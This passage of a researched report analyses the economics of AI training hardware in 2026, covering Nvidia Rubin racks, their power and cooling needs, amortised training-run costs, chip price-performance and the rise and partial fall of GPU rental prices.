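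Developers try hard to avoid this. They can keep all of a layer's experts in one rack and put other layers in other racks, so that a token crosses the slow network once between racks instead of sixteen times in every layer. A layer of a very large model seldom fits in eight chips, which is a good reason to want a domain of 72.

But this kind of training is still possible with smaller domains. DeepSeek trained V3 on servers of eight H800s, which have slower links than H100s. To reduce traffic between servers, it designed the router to send each token to experts in at most four of them. This took extra engineering and restricted which experts the model could choose. Layouts written for one size of domain also work poorly on another, which is part of the trouble with clusters of mixed chips such as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1.

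### The claim of a quarter of the GPUs

Nvidia's projection that Rubin racks need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell racks applies to mixture-of-experts models. It assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained within one month on 100 trillion tokens of text. Nvidia does not give the number format or how many parameters the model uses per token, and both would change the result.

A larger domain can't explain the saving, because both racks have 72 GPUs. In its June datasheet, NVIDIA also projected a fourfold saving for eight-Rubin servers over eight-Blackwell servers when training a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1, on 15 trillion tokens. It attributed that saving partly to a fourfold increase in 4-bit training speed. So the claimed savings come mostly from faster chips.

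Nvidia has cut Rubin's NVLink bandwidth by 17% and its memory bandwidth by 13% since the June datasheet. These cuts should have affected the figure, but it is still a quarter. The faster scale-out network may make up for the loss, the rounding may have been generous, or nobody may have redone the projection.

Nobody seems to have tested the figure independently. Lambda repeats it on its sales page, and Tom's Hardware reports it as Nvidia's claim, but neither has measured it. A proper test would train the same large model to the same quality on both kinds of rack and count the GPUs each needed to finish by the same deadline. Few outsiders could afford that, and Rubin racks only began reaching customers in August.

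### Larger domains, later than planned

*NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026) describes several larger domains that Nvidia announced in March 2026. The NVL576 joins eight of today's Rubin racks. The NVL144 puts 144 GPUs in a new cabinet called Kyber, and the NVL1152 joins eight of those cabinets. (Nvidia had earlier used the name NVL144 for the present 72-GPU rack, counting each GPU's two dies separately.) Joining racks requires a second layer of NVLink switches. In the NVL576 prototype, copper still connects the GPUs inside each rack, and optical cables connect the racks.

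Nvidia's Kyber rack was due in 2027. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that it had slipped to 2028 because of problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the cables inside the rack. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Nvidia denied the delay, and suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on its long-term plans, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). When Tom's Hardware asked, Nvidia said its roadmap was intact but did not address the delay.

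Rubin Ultra, the chip Nvidia had planned for Kyber, has also had problems. 大原 reports, citing several unnamed sources, that the package warped in manufacturing and that two rounds of prototypes failed to work. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but it left Rubin Ultra off the roadmap it showed in June.

Nvidia also plans to release Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation, in 2028. It will use the next version of NVLink, which Nvidia has indicated will allow larger domains, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026). Until one of these systems ships, Nvidia's customers have to design their training around 72 GPUs.

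### Heat, power and the building

Putting chips close together also concentrates their heat. An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so a rack of four needs about 40 kilowatts. A Blackwell rack needs about 120. For Rubin, Nvidia's data-centre plan allots 2,500 watts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. The rack itself draws somewhat less, because some of that power goes to cooling and networking elsewhere in the building. Many ordinary server rooms were built for 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack.

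Air can't easily remove this much heat from one cabinet. About 10 cubic metres of air would have to pass through the rack every second to carry away 180 kilowatts while warming by 15°C, and that would be a strong wind through tightly packed electronics. About three litres of water a second would remove the same heat with the same warming. Nvidia therefore cools the whole Rubin rack with liquid, without fans.

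The water can enter at up to 45°C, which is warm enough for outside air to cool it in most climates, so an operator can often skip refrigeration and use that electricity for computing. But the building still needs pipes to every rack, pumps, heat exchangers, outdoor coolers and very high-capacity electrical feeds. The power supply must also handle sudden swings in demand, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together during training. Nvidia has put capacitors in the rack to smooth these swings.

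Nvidia says that the new racks fit into existing liquid-cooled data centres. Operators that built for Blackwell can therefore upgrade more easily than those that filled air-cooled halls with H100s. Some server makers now sell data-centre equipment along with the computers. Supermicro offers cooling, power and networking with its Rubin racks, but its designs start at 5 megawatts. At Nvidia's 2,500 watts per GPU, that is enough for 2,000 Rubins, or about 28 racks.

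These power and cooling requirements keep most universities and smaller companies from owning a rack, even those that could afford the $5 million to $7.8 million that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* estimates for one. They can still rent, since Rubin racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The cloud company then provides the building, which is probably the main reason a laboratory without its own data centre can use these systems at all.

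Nvidia still sells Rubin in smaller systems. The HGX Rubin NVL8 has eight GPUs and can use the same kind of CPU as older servers. Its scale-up domain is no bigger than an H100 server's, but it has 3.6 times the memory. TechRadar reported that it also had the deepest of Nvidia's bandwidth cuts. The NVL4 has four GPUs, fits liquid-cooled servers and is meant mainly for scientific work.

Air-cooled Rubins are harder to find. Nvidia's datasheet gives no cooling method for the eight-GPU server, but its NVL4 figures are based on 1,800 watts per GPU. Eight chips at that power would produce over 14 kilowatts of heat, more than an entire H100 server. Buyers with only air cooling are mostly limited to earlier generations. Server makers offered air-cooled machines with eight Blackwells, and Nvidia was still shipping Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, in the quarter that ended in October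 2026. These machines are still good enough for small experiments and adapting existing models, which rarely need more than one server.

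## How much cheaper does a new generation make a training run?

A cluster lasts for years and a training run takes weeks or months, so the cost of a run depends on how much of the cluster's price one counts. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculate an amortised cost, which includes only the electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. They estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 at an amortised cost of $40 million, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

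### Pricing one run

The calculation starts with the price of a chip and scales it up. A complete Nvidia server has cost about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network that joins the servers adds 23%. Chips then lose value, mostly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues therefore assume that a chip's value falls as fast as the price-performance of new chips improves, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year at that rate. The cost of a run is then:

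value at start = purchase cost per chip × 0.72^(years since delivery)

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

energy cost = chip-hours × average power per chip × electricity price

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × the natural logarithm of 10). Average power includes each chip's share of the server's power and an allowance for cooling.

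Take the 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and assume the chips arrived a year earlier.

- The run takes 69 million chip-hours, or 7,930 chip-years.
- An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. With its share of the server and network, that becomes about $52,400, and a year later the hardware is worth $38,000.
- The hardware cost is 7,930 × $38,000 × 0.322, or about $97 million.
- At 75% of the server's maximum of 10 kilowatts, with 10% added for cooling and power losses, each of its eight chips uses about 1 kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $6 million.

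The run costs about $103 million in total. Buying the cluster would cost $5.2 billion, about fifty times as much. The run costs $103 million only if the owner has other work for the chips during the rest of their lives. If they stand idle half the time, the real cost of the run doubles.

Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of a run on GPUs could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. They also tested their method on OPT-175B, a language model whose developers at Meta recorded paying $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or nearly $2 million. The amortised method gave $700,000, and a second method, based on cloud rental prices, gave $1.5 million. Across their whole sample, rental prices gave costs about twice as high as the amortised method, so a developer that rents will probably pay more than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out the data-centre building and interest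 on borrowed money.

More than doubling the assumed depreciation rate, from 0.14 to 0.30, raised estimated costs by only 30% on average. When chips lose value faster, they lose a larger share of it during the run, but they are also worth less when the run starts.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Newer chips reduce the hardware cost if their speed rises faster than their price. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold, using the bit-normalised measure, by what buyers spent on them in 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 chips, and the best-selling ones count most.

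Average performance per dollar improved unevenly. Until mid-2024, it grew by only about 6% a year, because most spending went to H100s, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Some went to the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Spending then shifted to Blackwell, and the average roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell accounted for about four-fifths of spending, and the average was again almost flat.

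Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, which is about 40% a year. A trend line fitted through all twelve quarters gives the higher figure of 49% because most of the rise came in the middle.

Other estimates are lower, largely because they measure something different. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) came out in October, before Blackwell reached customers in volume, so its trend ends before the jump from Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, Rahman divides the release price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so a chip that sold in the millions counts the same as one that sold poorly. The 0.14 that Cottier and colleagues use equals about 38% a year, but it measures speed on 32-bit numbers and leaves out the gains from shorter formats. A developer still training in 16 bits should expect less than 49%, because some of the recent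 improvement applies only to 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's data also allow us to compare individual chips. The table shows the cost of a fixed amount of peak compute, with the cost on H100s at their 2025 price set to 100.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, H100 = 1 | Cost of the same peak compute | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 100 | sale price |
| Blackwell GB200 | 1.76 | 57 | sale price |
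| Blackwell GB300 | 2.33 | 43 | sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 23 | Amazon's own cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 17 | Google's own cost |

These figures assume that every chip reaches the same share of its peak speed. Nvidia's November 2025 benchmark provides some evidence for the 43. The table implies that a GB300 costs about $42,000, 1.6 times as much as an H100, so with the benchmark's fourfold speed-up the same training would have cost about 40.

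The drop from 57 to 43 is less certain because the GB300 is faster than the GB200 only in 4-bit training. In 8-bit training the two run at the same speed and the GB300 costs about 13% more, so a developer would pay 64 on GB300s, compared with 57 on GB200s. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200 racks. That speedup would outweigh the higher price, but it is Nvidia's best result, not its average.

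### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

The TPU v6e appears to cost less than half as much as a GB300 for the same peak compute. Most of that gap comes from comparing Google's costs with Nvidia's sale prices. Google and Amazon design their chips for their own data centres and did not sell them in the period the data cover, so Epoch AI estimated what they pay their manufacturing partners by adding the partner's margin to the cost of the components. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, which is much larger than that margin.

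Pricing the H100 on a similar basis removes most of the difference. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture. Using that price instead of $26,000 would lower the H100's figure from 100 to about 21, between the TPU v6e and Trainium2. The H100 is also an older design than either. So the table is good evidence that Google and Amazon save a great deal by not paying Nvidia's margin, but weak evidence that their engineers build better chips.

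An outside developer does not automatically get that saving. It rents TPUs or Trainiums from Google or Amazon at a price that includes the cloud provider's margin, which the figures of 17 and 23 exclude. Google has a strong incentive to price TPUs only a little below Nvidia's chips and keep the rest of the saving. Google's own AI researchers come much closer to paying 17.

### What a Rubin rack costs

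Nvidia does not publish a price for its Rubin racks. The most widely repeated estimate comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports that the bank expects a Vera Rubin NVL72 to cost the largest cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Memory accounts for $2 million of the Rubin rack's cost, about a quarter. That is 435% more than in the GB300 rack, according to the article's text, so the 485% in the headline appears to be an error.

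The GPUs account for about half the price of a Rubin rack, at $55,000 each. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, the GPUs in a GB300 rack cost about $2.5 million, so the GPU cost per rack has risen by 57%. The cost of the rest of the rack has risen from roughly $1.5 million to $3.8 million. Comparing chip prices alone, as the table above does, therefore makes Rubin look cheaper than it is. A Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as its GPUs, while a GB300 rack costs 1.6 times as much, almost exactly the ratio Cottier and colleagues found for older servers.

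Part of the increase in the memory bill pays for more memory. Tom's Hardware says the rack holds 54 TB of ordinary memory, about three times as much as the first Blackwell racks, and around $1 million of flash storage, which those racks hardly had. The rest of the increase comes from the memory shortage. The outlets disagree on what the $2 million covers. Wccftech describes it as ordinary memory plus HBM and doesn't mention storage.

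Other estimates of the rack's price fall on both sides of $7.8 million. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated $9.1 million, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. They argued that estimates of around $8 million relied on outdated memory prices, and expected HBM4 to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027. Morgan Stanley's estimate falls to about $6.7 million if cloud companies buy the memory modules themselves, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026), though they would still have to pay for the modules. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reports an analysis by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, that Nvidia was cutting the rack's memory capacity to reduce its cost. These are all analysts' estimates, and a large buyer's actual price depends on its contract.

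### Setting the price against the speed

A Rubin rack costs about 1.95 times as much as a GB300 rack. Its peak speed is 3.5 times as high at 8-bit precision and 2.3 times as high at 4-bit precision. On the bit-normalised measure, peak compute that cost 43 on GB300s would cost about 36 on Rubins. This modest saving depends on Rubin reaching the same share of its peak speed as the GB300 does.

Results published in November 2026 suggest that the new generation doesn't yet make a training run cheaper. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* reports that in that month's MLPerf Training round, 1,024 Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes. That makes Rubin 1.94 times as fast, and NVIDIA (2026) claims "up to 2x". The price of the rack rose by the same factor, so the new generation saved nothing on hardware cost alone.

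An owner also pays for the building, electricity and upkeep, and these do not double when the rack's price does. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates an owner's full cost per GPU-hour at $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. The next table divides the increase in hourly cost by the increase in training speed.

| Change | Test | Speed | Hourly cost | Cost of the same run |
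|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 to GB300 | Nvidia's best result at equal scale | × 1.6 | × 1.28 | 20% lower |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 GPUs, Nvidia | × 1.94 | × 1.51 | 22% lower |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, 256 GPUs, Google Cloud and CoreWeave | × 1.81 | × 1.51 | 16% lower |
| GB200 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, 256 GPUs, CoreWeave | × 2.7 | × 1.94 | 28% lower |
| GB200 to Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B, 72 GPUs, CoreWeave | × 1.9 | × 1.94 | about the same |

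The CoreWeave comparisons with the GB200 come from the company's own announcement. CoreWeave calculated the speed-ups from published results, and MLCommons has not verified them. The third row compares one company's machines with another's, so some of the difference may come from how well each company tuned its software.

The smallest model in the table, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no saving, and the largest, DeepSeek-V3, showed the most. This is as expected, because the rack's extra cost goes largely into memory and links, which a small model hardly needs. A frontier model with trillions of parameters might gain more than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, so a twofold gain does not refute Nvidia's claim that a far larger model needs a quarter as many GPUs. But Nvidia makes that claim on its product page without mentioning model size, and a buyer who relied on it would order half as many GPUs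 as these tests call for.

Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's performance in generating text to keep rising as programmers tune the software, as Blackwell's did, and its training performance will probably rise in the same way. If Rubin eventually trained 3.5 times as fast as the GB300, the hardware cost of a fixed run would fall by 44% even at $7.8 million a rack, and by 35% at Bernstein's $9.1 million.

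### The largest runs still cost more each year

The saving on a fixed amount of compute adds up over several generations. By the formula, a run the size of GPT-4's, estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $22 million on H100s and $9 million on GB300s, compared with the $40 million OpenAI spent. Better algorithms lower the cost further by reducing the compute a developer needs for the same result.

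The upfront cost has fallen too. Twenty-five GB300 racks could do the run in about 90 days at 40% utilisation. They would cost roughly $100 million, or $123 million with the network, compared with $800 million.

Developers at the frontier have not taken the saving as lower bills. They have bought more compute. The cost of the largest runs therefore follows from another division:

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

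Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.49 implies that costs should have risen about 3.4-fold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a very similar figure from Epoch AI, 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Over the longer period from 2016, Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). They projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

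Published estimates are below that projection. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's figures to chart the record cost of a training run, which by July 2026 had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. That is a doubling each year, to around $400 million. The formula gives a similar figure, about $515 million, for xAI's Grok 4, if xAI trained it on H100s at 40% utilisation. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the record would have passed $700 million by July 2026.

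Either spending on single runs has slowed or the newest and most expensive runs are missing from the data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but no published estimate of a run's cost matches that figure. He may have counted more than the final run, or known of a run that outsiders didn't.

Forecasts differ even more. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) puts a frontier run at $1.5 billion in 2026, rising to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if the memory shortage lasts. Matsuoka assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that compute per dollar improves by only 25% a year, or 10% in a shortage. These are scenarios, and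 his starting point is nearly four times the highest published estimate. But his assumption of slower improvement looks reasonable after Rubin's first results, because memory now makes up so much of the price.

Chips are getting cheaper, but frontier training is getting more expensive, so a developer on a fixed budget falls behind. If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, the same budget buys 2.2 times as much training compute after two years. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will be 25 times as large by then. A developer that started level with the frontier would have less than a tenth of its compute, or about a third if frontier compute grew only 2.5-fold a year.

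## Why did renting AI chips become more expensive in 2026?

When a new chip such as Blackwell does the same work for less money, rents for older chips such as the H100 should fall. They did for most of 2025. *Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, recorded falling rents that spring and summer for the H100 and its 2020 predecessor, the A100. Amazon cut its cloud prices for both by up to 45%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. In October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost as little as $1.70 an hour per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By March 2026 it cost $2.35, and rents for newer chips rose much more over the rest of the year.

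### How owners set rents

Once an owner has paid for an H100, running it costs about $0.32 an hour, which includes electricity and the 25 cents Matsuoka allows for operations. Any higher rent is better than leaving the chip idle, so $0.32 an hour is roughly the lowest an owner would accept.

When chips are plentiful, the newer chip limits the rent of the older one:

highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip × (old chip's speed ÷ new chip's speed)

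Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB200 costs its owner $1.84 an hour in total. If competition pushed its rent down to that level, an H100, which has 40% of the GB200's 16-bit speed, would rent for about $0.74. SemiAnalysis reports that most people in the business expected a steep fall like this, and owners competed on price to keep their chips busy.

In a shortage, the cost of a new chip no longer limits rents, because renters can't get one at anything near that cost. Rents rise until enough customers give up, which depends on how much the work is worth to them. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before demand drops. That multiple is a judgement from the firm's own experience, but demand was certainly strong. Coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models all needed more chips. AI developers also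 renewed their leases on old H100 clusters, so those chips never came back on the market. In March, SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left.

Rents also move differently depending on the contract. For on-demand chips, which customers can start and stop using at will, providers keep the same price until almost none or almost all of their machines are rented, so the price stays flat for months and then jumps. Providers privately negotiate contracts of three months to three years, and one-year prices react fastest to a shortage. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, often renting 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s at a time.

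In April 2026, Silicon Data (2026), which publishes rental indices, found that long contracts, which normally come with a discount, were barely cheaper than on-demand chips and sometimes more expensive, because buyers were paying for certainty. Customers who signed fixed-price contracts in earlier years now pay less than the current market rate, but only until their contracts end (聯合新聞網, *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, 2026).

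### The year's prices

The table shows rents per chip-hour from three sources. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, while the B200 and B300 are the Blackwell chips sold in eight-chip servers. The Silicon Data figures come from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The list prices are from Nebius, a neocloud that raised its rates by 17–21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index publisher.

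| Chip | Silicon Data, January | Silicon Data, August | Nebius list price, October | Index price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | just under $2 | close to $3 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | – | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | just under $5 | $5.50–5.80 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | – | $9.50 | $10.85 |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing advertised prices with completed deals. In mid-October, one index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from 36 listings, some of which may have attracted no customers. The index gives more weight to large rentals, whose buyers can usually bargain.

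The gap was much wider for the B200. Ornn, another index publisher, uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). The investor Tunguz reported that its B200 price more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Silicon Data's price was already nearly $5 in January and rose by less than 20% by August, so a claim about how much B200 rents rose means little without the name of the index. SemiAnalysis found customers paying Amazon $14 that spring, well above both indexes.

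S&P Global Energy has since begun publishing daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States under its Platts brand, long used for oil and gas prices. Each chip has an on-demand price and a price for interruptible service, which the provider can withdraw at short notice. Platts quotes both per chip-hour and per million tokens of generated text, for 16 prices in all. Subscribers receive these prices and a weekly report that started on 4 December.

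### Two versions of the October figures

In October a16z published Ornn's data for the year, and news sites reported two different sets of increases. (Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in the result, since a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announced its investment in the company.)

| Chip | Asianet Newsable | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
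| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | a rise, no figure | 9% |

Both articles describe their figures as rises since January. But Asianet Newsable also says that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been under straight-line depreciation, in which a chip loses the same amount of value each year for six years. Those are the lowest and highest figures in the right-hand column, so that column most likely shows how far rents were above the straight-line level, and the Russian article mislabels it as the rise since January.

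The arithmetic supports this for the H100. If a line starts at January's rent and falls by a sixth of that amount each year, it reaches 87% of January's rent by mid-October. A rent 35% above January's would then be about 55% above the line, close to the reported 54%. The same calculation gives a gap of about 200% for the H200, which doesn't match the reported figure. Perhaps a16z started some of its lines at a price other than January's.

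Dollar rents also support the 35% figure for the H100. If its rent was $2.74 in mid-October after rising 35%, it was $2.03 in January, close to Silicon Data's figure. A 54% rise would put the January rent at $1.78. So rents have probably risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January, though the evidence for the H200 is weaker. In either version, the H200's rent more than doubled.

### Is the newer chip cheaper to use?

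The November index lets us compare the chips on a single date. The B200 reaches about 2.25 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, slightly less than the GB200 version of Blackwell. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100.

| Chip | Rent per hour | 16-bit speed, PFLOPS | Rent per PFLOPS | Rent per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 1 | $2.95 | $0.88 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 1 | $6.88 | $1.43 |
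| B200 | $9.52 | 2.25 | $4.23 | $1.19 |

For a developer training in 16 bits, the B200 costs 43% more than the H100 for the same peak speed. But at Nebius' October list prices, the B200 is cheaper, at $3.78 per PFLOPS compared with $4.50 for the H100. So whether the newer chip is cheaper depends on which prices a renter can get. A developer that can train in 4 bits is usually better off with the B200, because it has a peak speed of 9 PFLOPS in that format and the H100 has no 4-bit mode.

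In the table, the H200 rents for 2.3 times as much as the H100 for the same arithmetic, probably because it has more memory. Matsuoka estimates that a large open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 needs about 750 GB for its parameters in 8 bits. That is too much for one server of eight H100s, but eight H200s have about 1,100 GB. Many renters in 2026 wanted to run models like this one, for which the H100 is poorly suited.

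The 29-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours. Renting them costs about $205 million at $2.95 an hour, up from $118 million at the October 2025 price of $1.70. The estimated cost for an owner is $103 million. On B200s at $9.52 an hour, the run would cost about $294 million, assuming the same utilisation. A developer renting 100,000 chips would negotiate its own price. Higher rents also affect owners, because a company that uses its own H100s for the run gives up the $205 million it could have earned by renting them out.

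### Memory, packaging and power

High rents normally attract more chips to the market, but several shortages slowed this in 2026, the most severe being in memory. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in the first quarter, according to Matsuoka, while the three main suppliers moved most of their production to HBM and server memory. Significant new factory capacity will arrive only in 2027 and 2028, and the leadership of SK hynix, one of the three suppliers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Memory now makes up 40–50% of an accelerator's component cost.

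SemiAnalysis reports that server makers then raised their prices by far more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies no longer expected a good return, so they delayed or abandoned new clusters. The memory shortage therefore kept chips off the rental market both by limiting how many Nvidia could make and by discouraging some cloud companies from buying them.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins dies and memory, is harder to measure because TSMC doesn't publish how many packages it makes. Each newer chip takes up more packaging capacity. A Rubin has twice as many processor dies as an H100 and eight working memory stacks instead of five, so the same packaging line can probably make little more than half as many Rubins as H100s. SemiAnalysis also found that TSMC was short of capacity for its 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses.

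Finished chips still need a building with electricity, and a large grid connection can take years. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs sitting in warehouses, partly for lack of power, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that data centres outside China will add 51 gigawatts in 2027, roughly double the 2026 figure. At Nvidia's planning figure of 2,500 watts per GPU, that would be enough for 20 million Rubins. S&P's analysts expect GPU server shipments alone to require more than 60 gigawatts of extra capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. If both forecasts are right, power should become much less of a limit after 2027. But construction had not yet begun on a quarter of the projects behind the 51 gigawatts.

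### Chips bought on credit

Neoclouds buy most of their chips with borrowed money. A neocloud first signs a customer to a contract of several years, then borrows against the chips and the contract, and repays the loan from the rent. The lender cares mainly about whether the customer will pay. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a newsletter that draws on press reports and company filings, reports that in November banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's own bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18%, which means investors saw a serious risk of default.

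Interest at that level matters for rents. Sellers advertise B300 servers at about $68,000 per GPU, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement*. Borrowing the whole sum at 18% would cost about $1.40 in interest per GPU-hour, compared with $0.62 at 8%. A chip-backed loan costs less than 18%, but a neocloud without a customer like Meta may not get one.

Other lenders and backers were also becoming more cautious. Waters reports that Nvidia reduced its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made the remaining commitments conditional on the neoclouds finding financing. Nscale, a British neocloud, increased its debt from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later and said it needed more cash.

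Lenders and investors also disagree about how long chips stay valuable. The largest cloud companies spread the cost of a GPU over five or six years in their accounts, while the investor Michael Burry thinks the chips will be obsolete in two or three, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. For a $68,000 B300, depreciation comes to $1.29 an hour over six years and $2.59 over three. Rents in 2026 support the longer estimate. The head of Crusoe, a data-centre company, said that H100s now rent for more than when they first became available in 2023. That can't be true of every provider, since Nvidia's cloud service charged $36,999 a month in 2023 for a server of eight H100s, or about $6.30 per GPU-hour. A shortage can also keep an old chip valuable for a year or two even if the chip won't stay useful for six years.

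### The November price cuts

On 25 November SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its on-demand price for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%, from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen), SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour because Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on them. Ornn's price for completed H200 rentals was $6.53.

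SpaceX's Blackwell price cut is weaker evidence of a falling market than it looks. The old price was far above the $9.52 and $10.85 in the November index and the new one is close to them, so SpaceX may have been charging small customers too much.

Other evidence of a weakening rental market is harder to dismiss. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, in which an executive at a company that rents some of Nvidia's most advanced chips said their multi-year rents had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. The head of another company, Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below October's average. Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to resell capacity they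 had rented.

Yet the main indices were fairly steady in early December, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. The indices may miss part of the change because most of their data come from neoclouds, while the largest cloud companies account for most of the demand. Even after an 8.8% drop, B200 rents are about twice their January level.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, answered that rents were falling for lots of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising, sometimes sharply, for large, complete clusters with fast links for training, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). He was defending his own prices, so the claim needs more support than his word, but it is plausible because companies reselling spare capacity mostly have small lots to offer. If he is right, the lower rents help developers that need chips for experiments but do little for anyone planning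 a frontier training run.

The best argument that rents will fall and stay lower is that they are far above owners' costs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB300 costs its owner $2.36 an hour in total, and the closely related B300 was renting for $10.85 in November. Owners would still make a large profit if rents halved, so a fall requires only enough new capacity for them to start competing again. Recent measures of spending on AI services have also levelled off, which may mean demand is weakening.

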